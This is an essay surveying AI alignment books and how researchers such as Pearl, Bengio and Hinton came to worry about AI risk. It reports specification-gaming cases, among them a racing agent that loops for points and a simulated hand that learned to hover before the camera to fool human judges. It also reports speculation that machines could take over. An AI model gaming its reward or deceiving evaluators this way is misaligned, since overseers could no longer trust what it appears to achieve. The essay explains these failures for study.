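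In Agency, Christian describes a DeepMind program that played most of the Atari games it was tested on at a superhuman level but scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first points come only after a long series of correct moves. Researchers made progress on the game by adding a reward for seeing something new on the screen. Another group then put a television inside a maze, and an agent rewarded in this way stopped in front of it and stayed, because the changing picture supplied more novelty than the rest of the maze.

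Normativity overlaps most with *Human Compatible*. It covers inverse reinforcement learning and the value of keeping a machine unsure about its objective. In one of its more hopeful stories, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip in about an hour from people who only told it which of two clips looked more like a backflip.

### A risk score that can't be fair in every way

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges may see the score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, and *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how it was done. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was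 charged with a new offence within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

The table gives their results, with the reoffending rates that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated from the same data.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of everyone who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
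| False-positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share of those with a high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the precision figures show. Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different base rates, a score with equal precision in both cannot also have equal false-positive rates and equal miss rates. The four quantities are tied together by an equation, in which p is the base rate:

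false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people.

- **Base rate of 50%.** Of the 500 people who will reoffend, the score catches 300. These have to make up 60% of everyone with a high score, so 500 people have high scores and 200 of them won't reoffend. That is 200 out of 500 non-reoffenders, a false-positive rate of 40%.
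- **Base rate of 20%.** Of the 200 people who will reoffend, the score catches 120. By the same reasoning, 200 people have high scores and 80 of them won't reoffend. That is 80 out of 800 non-reoffenders, or 10%.

An innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to get a high score, even though the score has the same precision and miss rate for both groups. With Broward County's base rates, the same precision and miss rate would give false-positive rates of about 42% and 26%. A large part of the gap that ProPublica found would therefore appear even if the score were equally good for both groups on these two measures.

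The designers could close the gap by making the score less precise for one group. But a high score would then mean a different level of risk depending on the defendant's race, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that state a probability, except when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The theorem also applies to a human judge who estimates risk without a computer.

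Christian gives both sides of the dispute over COMPAS. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's *Book Review* of *The Alignment Problem*, who had also reviewed the book, wrote a page of notes on the case for COMPAS, thinking Christian had left it out, and then found it a few pages later. For a researcher, the theorem is a more serious problem than a badly chosen dataset would be, because "fair" includes several demands that no score can meet together. Somebody has to choose between them before writing the objective.

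COMPAS is also a case of ordinary misspecification. It is supposed to measure the risk of crime, but the records contain arrests and charges, which also depend on where the police look.

COMPAS is a poor guide to the dangers of more powerful AI, though. Perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the conflict between the fairness measures, so the conflict shrinks as AI becomes more capable and predicts better.

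### The boat that never finished the race

Christian's other famous case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained a reinforcement learning agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. They assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

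The targets resemble a standard technique called reward shaping. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it and so has nothing to learn from. Shaping adds small rewards along the way. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the same method when he tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. *The Alignment Problem* (2020) tells the story in a passage that Shah reproduces in his review. Skinner first waited for the bird to swipe at the ball, but it never did. He then rewarded anything remotely similar, starting with a glance at the ball, and within minutes the pigeon was sending it off the walls of the box.

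These extra rewards can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. As Christian tells the story, they gave it points for getting closer and took none away for moving away. They came back after a long weekend to find it riding in circles as fast as it could, because it earned points on half of every lap.

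Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards are safe to add. The Ng here is Andrew Ng, who later made the Mars comparison. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

(This leaves out the discount that many problems apply to later rewards.) Over a whole journey, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra rewards add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. A loop ends where it started, so it earns no extra reward. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal in metres, a lap that takes it 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 10 − 10 = 0 points, compared with 10 under the original scheme. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward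 can change which behaviour is best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

Christian draws a simpler rule from this, which is to reward states of the world rather than actions. He tells of a friend who praised his small daughter for sweeping rather than for the clean floor, so she tipped the dirt out and swept it up again.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains the boat in these terms. The points for targets don't come from a potential, so the boat can return to the same place with more points than it had before. The theorem wouldn't have been enough to fix this, because it guarantees only that shaping won't change what is best under the original reward. Clark and Amodei had used the game's score as the only reward, with no separate reward for winning the race, so someone still had to realise that scoring points was different from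 winning.

Clark and Amodei suggested letting the agent imitate human players or learn from human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe how feedback can also fail. In one experiment, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. By 2020 the team had collected around 60 examples of systems that satisfied their stated objective without doing what their designers intended.

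### From a boat to a catastrophe

The boat is harmless. To conclude from cases like this that AI is a danger to humanity, one must also assume, as Russell does, that future systems will be much more capable and that people won't be able to correct some of the failures in time.

There is some evidence that ability makes bad objectives worse. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a poor algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and end up doing roughly what its designers wanted, while a very good one finds it. Christian describes an experiment from the early 1990s in which this happened. David Ackley and Michael Littman built a small simulated world with food, predators and trees, in which agents inherited their reward functions, with mutations, and learned during their lives. Many agents inherited a liking for trees, which helped them while they were less skilled at staying near trees, because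 trees hid them from predators. As they got older, they became so good at it that they never left, and starved.

The same Littman made the airbag objection. His experiment is probably the book's best small example of what he thought it was too early to study.

But not all the failures in the book get worse as systems become more capable. The most alarming of those that don't involves a 1990s model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors considered asthma so dangerous that they sent these patients straight to intensive care, where most recovered. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept them alive.

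| Failure | What went wrong | With a more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Photo software labels people as gorillas | The software recognises some people badly | Better |
| COMPAS | Measures of fairness conflict | Better, as predictions approach perfection |
| Pneumonia model | Survival reflects the treatment patients got | No better, if it learns only to predict deaths from the same records |
| Racing boat | Points stand in for finishing | Worse, because it finds loopholes more easily |
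| Simulated agents | A liking for trees stands in for survival | Worse |

The cases that made *The Alignment Problem* relevant to readers outside AI are mostly near the top of this table, and the cases that support an argument about powerful AI are at the bottom. Christian's view that they are all one problem is reasonable if the problem is getting machines to do what people want. It is less convincing as a forecast, because someone could fix every failure in the upper rows without learning much about those in the lower rows.

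The premise about correction is harder to support with documented failures. People caught every failure in the book, or Christian couldn't have written about it, so the collection can't show how many failures people miss or that they will always catch the serious ones. The pneumonia case suggests how a failure could go unnoticed. The researcher Rich Caruana had trained a neural network on the same records. The hospital never used it, but it would probably have gone wrong in the same way, and nobody could see the rule inside it. A colleague noticed the asthma rule only because he was building a second, simpler model that a person could read. About twenty years later, with better tools, Caruana found that chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 also counted as good signs.

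Christian doesn't fully accept the second premise. He told Wiblin that he expects AI to advance gradually, in forms today's researchers would recognise, and that the evidence suggests people can align present-day systems. He was less worried about machines that deliberately deceive people than about ones that produce whatever works, true or not. But he warned that methods for seeing inside neural networks were perhaps five years behind the most capable systems. In 2024 he told Hamilton, in *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian*, that the methods used on ChatGPT and Claude had worked better than he would have imagined a few years earlier, though nobody knew how well they would work on more capable models.

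Christian has a broader worry about losing control, which has little to do with superintelligence. A simplified model of the world can become accurate by changing the world to fit it. If a self-driving car doesn't recognise jaywalkers and runs them over, people will stop jaywalking, and the car's model will then be correct. Christian considers climate change an alignment problem too, because societies maximised profit and output without accounting for sea levels. Wiblin objected that people have long known about climate change and that competing interests stop them fixing it. This is a fair objection, and it also applies to AI, where a company might understand a flaw and release the product anyway.

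### Persuasion by osmosis

Christian told Wiblin that he put the biased algorithms first as an "on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about the safety of self-driving cars, let alone human-level AI. Once readers have seen a program's mistake put someone in jail, he can gently shift their attention to the near future, where similar mistakes might happen on a larger scale. He preferred to persuade people "by osmosis" rather than argue point by point. He also thought the field could retire thought experiments like the paperclip maximiser, since it had real failures to point to.

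The Bayesian Investor reviewer, who began the book sceptical of its focus on present-day AI, thought Christian arranged these problems so that readers would wonder whether they were a small part of a larger problem. The reviewer also found it hard to tell how serious Christian thought the threat was. Christian attributes the belief that AI might be "literally how the world will end" to a growing number of people in the field.

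A weakness of this approach is that readers can accept the lessons about present failures without going on to consider extinction. Grabb warmly recommends the book to forensic psychiatrists, and the lessons he draws for them concern biased sentencing scores, opaque recommendations and how AI models will respond to suicidal patients. He doesn't mention extinction. Christian might not count that as a failure, since he told Hamilton he hoped the book would serve judges, doctors and policymakers as a basic course in machine learning.

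He made little attempt to win over committed sceptics. He wasn't very interested in interviewing people who thought advanced AI was a century away, and he told Wiblin that those who aren't worried "won't read the book anyway". His one direct argument against the sceptics was that if they are right, society will have wasted only a few tens of millions of dollars on an insurance policy.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a team working on risks from advanced AI, paid Christian $60,859 under a contract to promote the book, and said it hoped to generate interest in AI alignment "among academics and others". The payment suggests that people concerned about AI risk expected the book's technical framing to interest academics, but it doesn't show whether the plan worked. It also means that people who already agreed with the book's message paid for some of its visibility. Christian said that computer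 scientists were among his keenest readers, although they already knew much of the story.

### The same failures, different conclusions

Other authors drew different conclusions from very similar failures. O'Neil cited unfair algorithms to argue that the companies and agencies using them should be held accountable now. She later praised Christian's book for its survey of work on fairness, but she could value that survey without sharing any concern about superintelligence.

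Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* in 2019, the same year as *Human Compatible*. One of her students had trained a neural network to tell photographs with animals in them from photographs without. It did well, but the student found that it relied partly on blurred backgrounds, which are common in animal photographs because photographers focus on the animal. Christian could have used this example alongside the pneumonia model. Mitchell, who also criticised Russell's argument directly, thought such failures suggest that machines don't understand the images they classify and that human-level AI is a long way off. She worried more about people trusting machines that lack intelligence than about machines becoming too intelligent.

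The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both of New York University, made a similar argument in *Rebooting AI* (2019). They described deep learning as brittle and opaque, and wanted researchers to build common sense about things like time, space and cause into AI. They joked that anyone worried about a robot attack should start by closing the door, because robots have trouble with doorknobs. They thought a machine with common sense would also be less likely to follow an instruction so literally that it caused a disaster.

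These authors and Christian mostly agree about what happened in each experiment, but they disagree about what kind of failure is typical. The animal classifier failed because it had learned too little about animals, so a researcher who considers it typical will naturally conclude that such systems are nowhere near taking over anything and expect progress to be slow. The boat failed while beating human players at the task its designers had actually set, so a researcher who considers that failure typical will expect progress to be dangerous.

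The forecast that powerful AI was far away has done badly. Christian complained in 2021 that sceptics kept raising the standard once machines had met it. A few years earlier, they had pointed to a test that Davis helped design, in which a machine must work out what "it" refers to in a sentence. Language models could now pass it. But Mitchell, Marcus and Davis were right that a system can do very well on a test for the wrong reasons, and this is more worrying in a capable system than in a weak one. A reader who accepts their examples but rejects their forecast could therefore end up closer to Russell's view.

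### Textbooks

Russell's argument may have reached the most computer science students through *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. By their count, more than 1,500 universities have used it. Earlier editions taught the standard model, which assumes that the machine knows the right objective. Russell and Norvig drop that assumption in the preface to the fourth edition (2020). They introduce the problem in the first chapter, and later present the off-switch game and a version of the paperclips-and-staples example as ordinary technical material. They discuss ethics and safety towards the end.

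A textbook influences readers differently from a popular book. A student who has to work out a robot's best move when the robot is unsure what a person wants will learn to treat that problem as part of AI, whatever she thinks about extinction. But lecturers choose which chapters to teach, and the new material shows only what the textbook's two authors, one of whom had just written *Human Compatible*, believe the field should teach.

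Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and is one of the researchers Christian covers, published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024. He begins with catastrophic risks, including deliberate misuse and races between companies or countries, and treats the control of individual AI systems as only one part of the subject. He borrows heavily from the engineering of other hazardous technologies, where serious accidents often have several causes. He also writes at length about conflicts between many people and many machines, which Christian planned to cover in his tenth chapter before he ran out of time. Students who read Hendrycks's book have usually chosen a course on AI safety, unlike most of Russell and Norvig's readers, who only signed up to learn AI.

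## The view that the technical framing won researchers over

Many academics who dismissed *Superintelligence* criticized who was making the argument and how it sounded much more than they addressed whether it was right. If those were their real objections, they should have been much more receptive to the same warning from a leading AI researcher using the field's own language. People who think the technical framing won researchers over usually have Russell in mind, because he had that standing and wrote in that language.

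In the first chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell calls the people who were worried about AI by 2010 "mostly outsiders". For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) interviewed 23 prominent people in and around AI. He noted, as Ramez Naam had, that the famous people warning about AI weren't experts in it. Ford thought the researchers' opinions deserved significant weight because they knew the technology better than almost anyone else.

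Reviewers quickly recognized the value of Russell's reputation. The Bayesian Investor review of *Human Compatible* credits him with much more relevant prestige than any earlier author on the subject. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review*, wrote half-jokingly that the book was valuable as an object because it was "a crystallized proof" that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing about. He also thought Russell had made superintelligence sound normal, mostly by sticking to present-day technology and a household robot. Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, recalled a professional responding to the idea of AI risk with a lazy personal attack, and called the book a "key tool for outreach". But all three reviewers were predicting how other people would react.

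### Judea Pearl

The best-known convert is Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, largely for showing how machines can reason with probabilities. In his endorsement on the cover of *Human Compatible*, he writes that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. He contrasts Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists", which fits the messenger explanation very well.

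Publishers collect cover endorsements to sell books, and Pearl was not a neutral reader, since Russell had written an account of Pearl's scientific contributions in 2012. But an endorsement only has to praise the book, and Pearl also said it had changed his mind, which is a reason to take him seriously. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, called it essential reading, and James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute thought it might be the most important book about AI so far, but neither mentioned changing his mind.

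It is hard to tell what view Pearl converted from. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with the science journalist Dana Mackenzie, he was hopeful about ethical machines. Commonweal quotes him as wanting to lead a machine into temptation "and have it say, 'No.'" He thought a machine with a model of cause and effect could compare what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently. It could then have something like regret, and use it to behave better.

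But Pearl was already worried. When Ford asked him in 2018 whether there was anything to be concerned about, he replied, "We have to worry about artificial intelligence." He thought people were breeding a new species of intelligent animal, which would be tame at first, like chickens and dogs, but would eventually act for itself. He didn't know how to be careful about this without suppressing science, and he preferred not to debate regulation. Ford finished his interviews that August, more than a year before *Human Compatible* came out, so the book can't have given Pearl the idea that AI might be dangerous. It could have made him more worried, or he could have just been happy to agree with a colleague.

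Pearl has returned to the subject several times since. On Lex Fridman's podcast (*Judea Pearl*), he said he was concerned that the new species could take over the world, but felt he knew too little to contribute to the argument. In September 2023, his old co-author Mackenzie interviewed him for the magazine of the American Statistical Association (*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie 2023). "I used to feel safe about AI," Pearl told him. He had compared intelligent machines to teenagers, who think faster than their parents but mostly turn out well, though occasionally one becomes a Putin. This no longer comforted him, because the machines might be a hundred million times faster. When Mackenzie reminded him of their hopes for regret, Pearl answered that however well people programmed a machine to be responsible, it might still decide that it wanted to dominate the world.

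Pearl clearly changed his mind about the problem Russell wrote about, but he doesn't mention Russell's book in the interview or say when he stopped feeling safe. His account is also hard to reconcile with what he told Ford five years earlier. Perhaps he felt both ways at once, as people often do about a distant danger.

The interview came after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a commenter on the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* listed Pearl among the researchers whose minds GPT-4 had changed. It did change his view of what programs can learn about causes. He had argued that a program which only observes data cannot answer questions about cause and effect, but he told Mackenzie that he hadn't allowed for the data being text, in which people have already written down what causes what. However, he thought ChatGPT was slowing progress towards general AI by drawing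 resources away from better methods, and that its being "so stupid" might be a blessing. Someone frightened by GPT-4 would be unlikely to say that, so the model is not an obvious explanation for his fear.

Pearl was still worried in January 2026, when he spoke to Sam Harris in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026). He said he could see no theoretical obstacle to a machine taking over, and named Russell as one of the other people concerned about it. Harris then described Russell's proposal to keep machines permanently unsure of what people want. Pearl called it "a nice frame", but he saw nothing to stop a new species from getting round it. He argued that an intelligent machine has to explore its surroundings, just as a baby in a crib plays with its toys to find out which ones make a noise. People are part of those surroundings, so the machine might play with them too.

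Russell thinks a machine is dangerous when people give it the wrong objective, whereas Pearl worries that it will find objectives of its own, however carefully people write the reward function. He therefore shares Russell's concern without relying much on Russell's argument, and he doubts the solution. He also told Harris that he wouldn't stop working on AI, because he wanted to understand himself. In terms of the four degrees of being won over, Pearl agrees that the problem is real, and he once gave the book credit for that, but he hasn't changed his own work because of it. He is a good example of someone who disliked the people giving the warning, but not of an opponent who gave in, because there is little sign that he ever rejected the claim.

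### A data scientist who read both books

A Finnish data scientist called Ada compared *Human Compatible* with *Superintelligence* in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022), which Pearl never did in any detail. She had a master's degree in computer science, specialising in algorithms and machine learning, and worked in industry. As a student, she had found fears of an AI apocalypse funny or irritating. Her professors had taught her that the real dangers were biased data, military and police uses, and lost jobs. She later helped run a group in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many people there took AI risk very seriously.

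Ada gave up on *Superintelligence* in 2019 and finished it in 2021. She told friends that some of it was so weird that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". She was especially put off by Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might copy the values of superintelligent machines built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse, and by a passage about using lie detectors to stop people from secretly developing AI. Such passages made it hard for her to take the more sensible parts seriously, although she thought Bostrom explained well why the obvious safety measures would fail.

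She read *Human Compatible* next and liked it much more. The technical parts seemed credible, the equations "were actually math", and Russell connected the risk to things like recommendation systems without trying to sound scary. She concluded that AI risk was "not some random nonsense" and that people could study it in meaningful ways. But the risk still seemed very far from any method she knew, and even after taking a course on AI safety, she had no settled opinion. Russell got her to take the question seriously, which Bostrom had failed to do, but he didn't persuade her further. Some of the contrast may also come from the order in which she read them, since almost any book would seem sober after one that discusses the multiverse.

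Ada also describes a friend who researched algorithms and had no connection with effective altruism. He asked her for some reading and went through both books. He found *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts" but thought Russell was "clearly not a madman". He wondered why Russell considered AI risk so important when the machine learning professor at their own university didn't, and eventually decided the subject was too weird to get involved in. His reaction supports the messenger explanation but also suggests its limits. Russell's standing led him to consider the argument, but readers who judge the question by who believes it will also find distinguished researchers who disagree, and some may be at their own university.

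Technical language could also fail by making the problem look too ordinary. In 2019, Ada looked at *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that describes the risks in terms of things like reward functions. She saw it as a list of good habits that any machine learning engineer would already know, and she assumed that companies would solve these problems for their own reasons. She accepted that the problems were real, but she was no closer to believing in a catastrophe than a critic of Bostrom who thought AI risk was absurd.

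She also found evidence against her own preference. On the AI safety course, she looked for people who had known machine learning before they became interested in safety and asked what had convinced them. All three who replied said that *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. They had chosen to take a course on the subject, so they weren't typical, but the philosophical framing evidently didn't put off everyone with a technical background.

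### Newcomers and people who already agreed

Most of the other first-person accounts of *Human Compatible* come from readers who had no earlier objection to drop. *Human compatible book review* (Lovelace, 2021) is a favourable account by a data scientist who works on transport planning. He had heard Russell on a *Guardian* podcast, and this was the first book he had read on the subject. He wrote that it greatly improved his understanding, and he shared Russell's surprise at the AI100 report's doubts about superhuman AI. His review shows that the book could persuade a technically trained reader who was new to the subject, but not whether Russell would have persuaded the panel that wrote the report.

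*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* is by someone who was also just learning about alignment, and who had enough doubts about Russell's proposal to put "I'm Scared" in the title. Other enthusiasts were already sympathetic. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review on an effective altruism forum, recommends the book to everyone who builds AI. TurnTrout had spent two summers working at Russell's research centre. In an online discussion of Alexander's review, a commenter who had talked with Russell wrote that the book matched their own reasons for believing in the risk much better than the traditional futurist story did. This is useful evidence that some people had reached the same conclusion through reasoning like Russell's, but the commenter already believed in the risk.

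### Where are the converts to *The Alignment Problem*?

No professor, doctoral student or laboratory researcher seems to have said publicly that Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* changed their mind about AI risk. Christian's page for the book quotes praise from Russell, Cathy O'Neil, the astronomer Martin Rees and others, but none of them says there that it changed their mind. Several of them had also endorsed *Human Compatible*, as had Christian himself. Rees praised both books for avoiding hype, which suggests that their tone appealed to a senior scientist.

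The clearest career change connected with *The Alignment Problem* is that of its author, Brian Christian, who went back to university at 39 to start a doctorate at Oxford. When Wood asked him why in *Brian Christian*, he said that writing the book had left him with a sense of something unfinished.

The lack of converts from *The Alignment Problem* is weak evidence that the messenger mattered more to academics than the technical language. Christian used the language and examples of machine learning at least as thoroughly as Russell did, so his book should have produced some converts if the language was what persuaded academics. But he was a writer, and nobody could cite his book as proof that a leading AI researcher was worried. The evidence is weak because Christian argued much less directly for catastrophe, and a reader could finish his book with a different view of AI and not think of it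 as a conversion.

People trying to reach academics used both books. In June 2022, Vael Gates gave a Stanford seminar based on more than 70 interviews with AI researchers about the benefits and risks of their work. The reading list in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022) includes Russell's *Human Compatible* and Christian's *The Alignment Problem* but not *Superintelligence*. After those interviews, Gates apparently thought the first two were better books to offer researchers. It is unclear whether anyone in the audience read them.

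### Who writes about changing their mind

Few people write an essay about a book that didn't change their mind. Ada's friend, for example, was the kind of reader the technical framing was supposed to win over, but he read both books and decided not to get involved. He is in the record only because Ada happened to write down what he told her.

Public accounts can greatly overstate how many academics a book persuaded if those it persuaded are more likely to speak up. Suppose 1,000 academics read *Human Compatible* and it persuades 100 of them. If one in ten of the persuaded says so in public, there will be ten accounts of conversion. If one in 300 of the other 900 writes about the book, there will be three accounts from people it didn't persuade. Anyone who read all thirteen would think the book had persuaded about three-quarters of its academic readers, when it had persuaded a tenth. Cover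 endorsements are even less representative, because publishers leave out unfavorable ones.

People who are already worried about AI are also a poor guide to what changes minds, because a book can be popular among them without having persuaded any of them. When Ada asked the believers she knew what they had read before they were convinced, the most common answer was that they had always known the subject was important and had started reading about it for that reason.

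Social pressure also affects what people admit to. Ada had avoided telling her effective altruist friends that she didn't believe in AI risk, and she noticed that she discussed it with them in an "AI safety compatible" mode, sounding more comfortable with their assumptions than she was. Some of Christian's interviewees would express their doubts about safety research only off the record. In many computer science departments, the pressure was instead to hide concern about AI risk, and Russell said in 2015 that senior researchers were coming round in private. A professor persuaded by *Human Compatible* might have had good reasons not to tell colleagues who still thought the subject was nonsense. The number of public converts could therefore understate how many academics were persuaded, even though such converts are heavily overrepresented in the testimony.

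## The view that progress in AI, more than any book, changed minds

Yoshua Bengio endorsed *Human Compatible* and later explained in detail what it changed for him, which most endorsers never do. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the most cited computer scientist alive, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning. His account mostly supports the view that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did far more to change researchers' minds than anything in print.

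### What Bengio took from the book

Bengio's full endorsement appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores*. He wrote that the book addresses "a fundamental challenge for humanity", namely machines that do what people ask but not what they intend, and called it "Essential reading if you care about our future."

Bengio read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible*. Four years later, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that the book had made him more aware of a possible existential risk, and that he had understood Russell's argument intellectually. But he hadn't taken in what it meant for him and his career, and he still believed that AI research was on a good course overall. He expected things to turn out well with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination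 and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and kept trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call system 2.

He had several reasons for this, which he says were still common among AI researchers in 2023. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought that AI that far off would probably work quite differently from current methods, which made it difficult to design safety mechanisms for it. This last reason is very close to Michael Littman's airbag objection, which Bengio still held after reading Russell's book, although the book was meant to answer it.

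People often misremember what they used to think, but Bengio's comments from 2019 are on record. That year, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article arguing that intelligent machines would have no built-in drive to dominate. Russell disputed it in a Facebook discussion, reproduced in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Bengio wrote there that it wasn't clear people could solve the problem of misaligned machines, though it was reasonable to think they eventually would. He liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about what might hurt people, and thought it wasn't too early to start thinking about these issues, but he added that such machines were "not for tomorrow". These comments fit the 2023 essay closely. Turner, in his *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, doubted that the discussion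 had significantly changed anyone's mind.

Bengio's endorsement was honest, since he did think the problem was fundamental and the book worth reading. In 2019 he wasn't worried about where his own research was heading, but a shopper who saw the endorsement could easily have concluded that one of the founders of deep learning now was. In terms of the four degrees of being won over, he agreed that the problem was real but didn't rank it among the most important or change his work. We know this only because he wrote about it later. Judea Pearl's endorsement at least mentions a change of mind, but most endorsements don't, and someone persuaded to almost any degree could have written them.

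### ChatGPT and a shorter timeline

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, and the ones he found suggested to him that it was still far from system 2 reasoning. But within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. ChatGPT had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected, and it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 was visibly better at this, and he thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data.

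This was awkward for Bengio because he and other researchers had argued in papers that such systems lacked something needed for deliberate reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a training method that might supply it. If scaling alone had got this far, and a method for closing the remaining gap might already exist, human-level AI could be close. His estimate of how long it would take fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

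He then signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and started reading more about AI safety. He concluded from this reading that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that he had been helping in the race to build such agents. By then he also worried about people misusing AI, a concern that doesn't depend on arguments about reward functions. Someone could cheaply adapt a harmless language model for a malicious purpose, or turn it into an agent that acts on the internet.

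Bengio thinks the shorter timeline was only part of what changed. He writes that researchers find it painful to consider that their work might be destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments, and that he had been "somehow looking the other way". When he wrote the essay, his grandson was 20 months old. A danger 5 to 20 years away would reach the boy while he was at school or starting work, rather than strangers centuries later.

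Bengio's later accounts leave out more and more of the period before ChatGPT. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, from a talk in April 2025, Bengio (2025) dates the change to January 2023, when his grandson was playing with old toys and he was playing with ChatGPT. In January 2026, he told Goldman (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, that he had started to understand the possibility of catastrophic risks roughly three years earlier. This can't be literally true, because he had discussed that possibility with LeCun and Russell in 2019. Perhaps he now means something stronger by "understand", or perhaps a short interview has no room for a book he read and mostly set aside. Anyone who read only the 2026 interview would conclude that Russell had no influence on him.

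Bengio has changed his work since then. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit developing what he calls Scientist AI, which would make honest predictions about the world without having goals of its own. Russell's proposed machine still has an aim, so Bengio has moved further from the standard model than Russell did. Bengio told Goldman that this research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". He still worries, though. CBS News headlined a November 2026 interview with him *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

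### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind in the same months, and he doesn't seem to have credited any book. Rothman (2023) reports in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* that Hinton had spent decades on a project he thought might succeed a century later. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the murderous computer was a neural network, because it made his unfashionable technology look promising.

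Hinton became more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. He once answered a request from Fox News with "Fox News is an oxy moron", then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It replied that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it replied that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Rothman reports that Hinton was astonished. In May 2023 Hinton left Google, partly because of his age, and began to warn about an existential threat from AI.

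His timeline had shortened much as Bengio's had. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he said he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did. The University of Oxford's *We Might Be Doomed, But It's Not a New Idea* reports that he began 2023 believing the threat was several decades off. In November 2026, TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quoted him as saying that ten years earlier he hadn't believed AI would get this far.

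Hinton also changed his mind about how people and digital intelligence compare. He told Lazarus, in an interview for *The Spectator*, that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed that brains were better than the machines imitating them. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that this change of mind was part of why he left Google. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* says that he now thinks the kind of digital intelligence behind ChatGPT may have an unexpected advantage.

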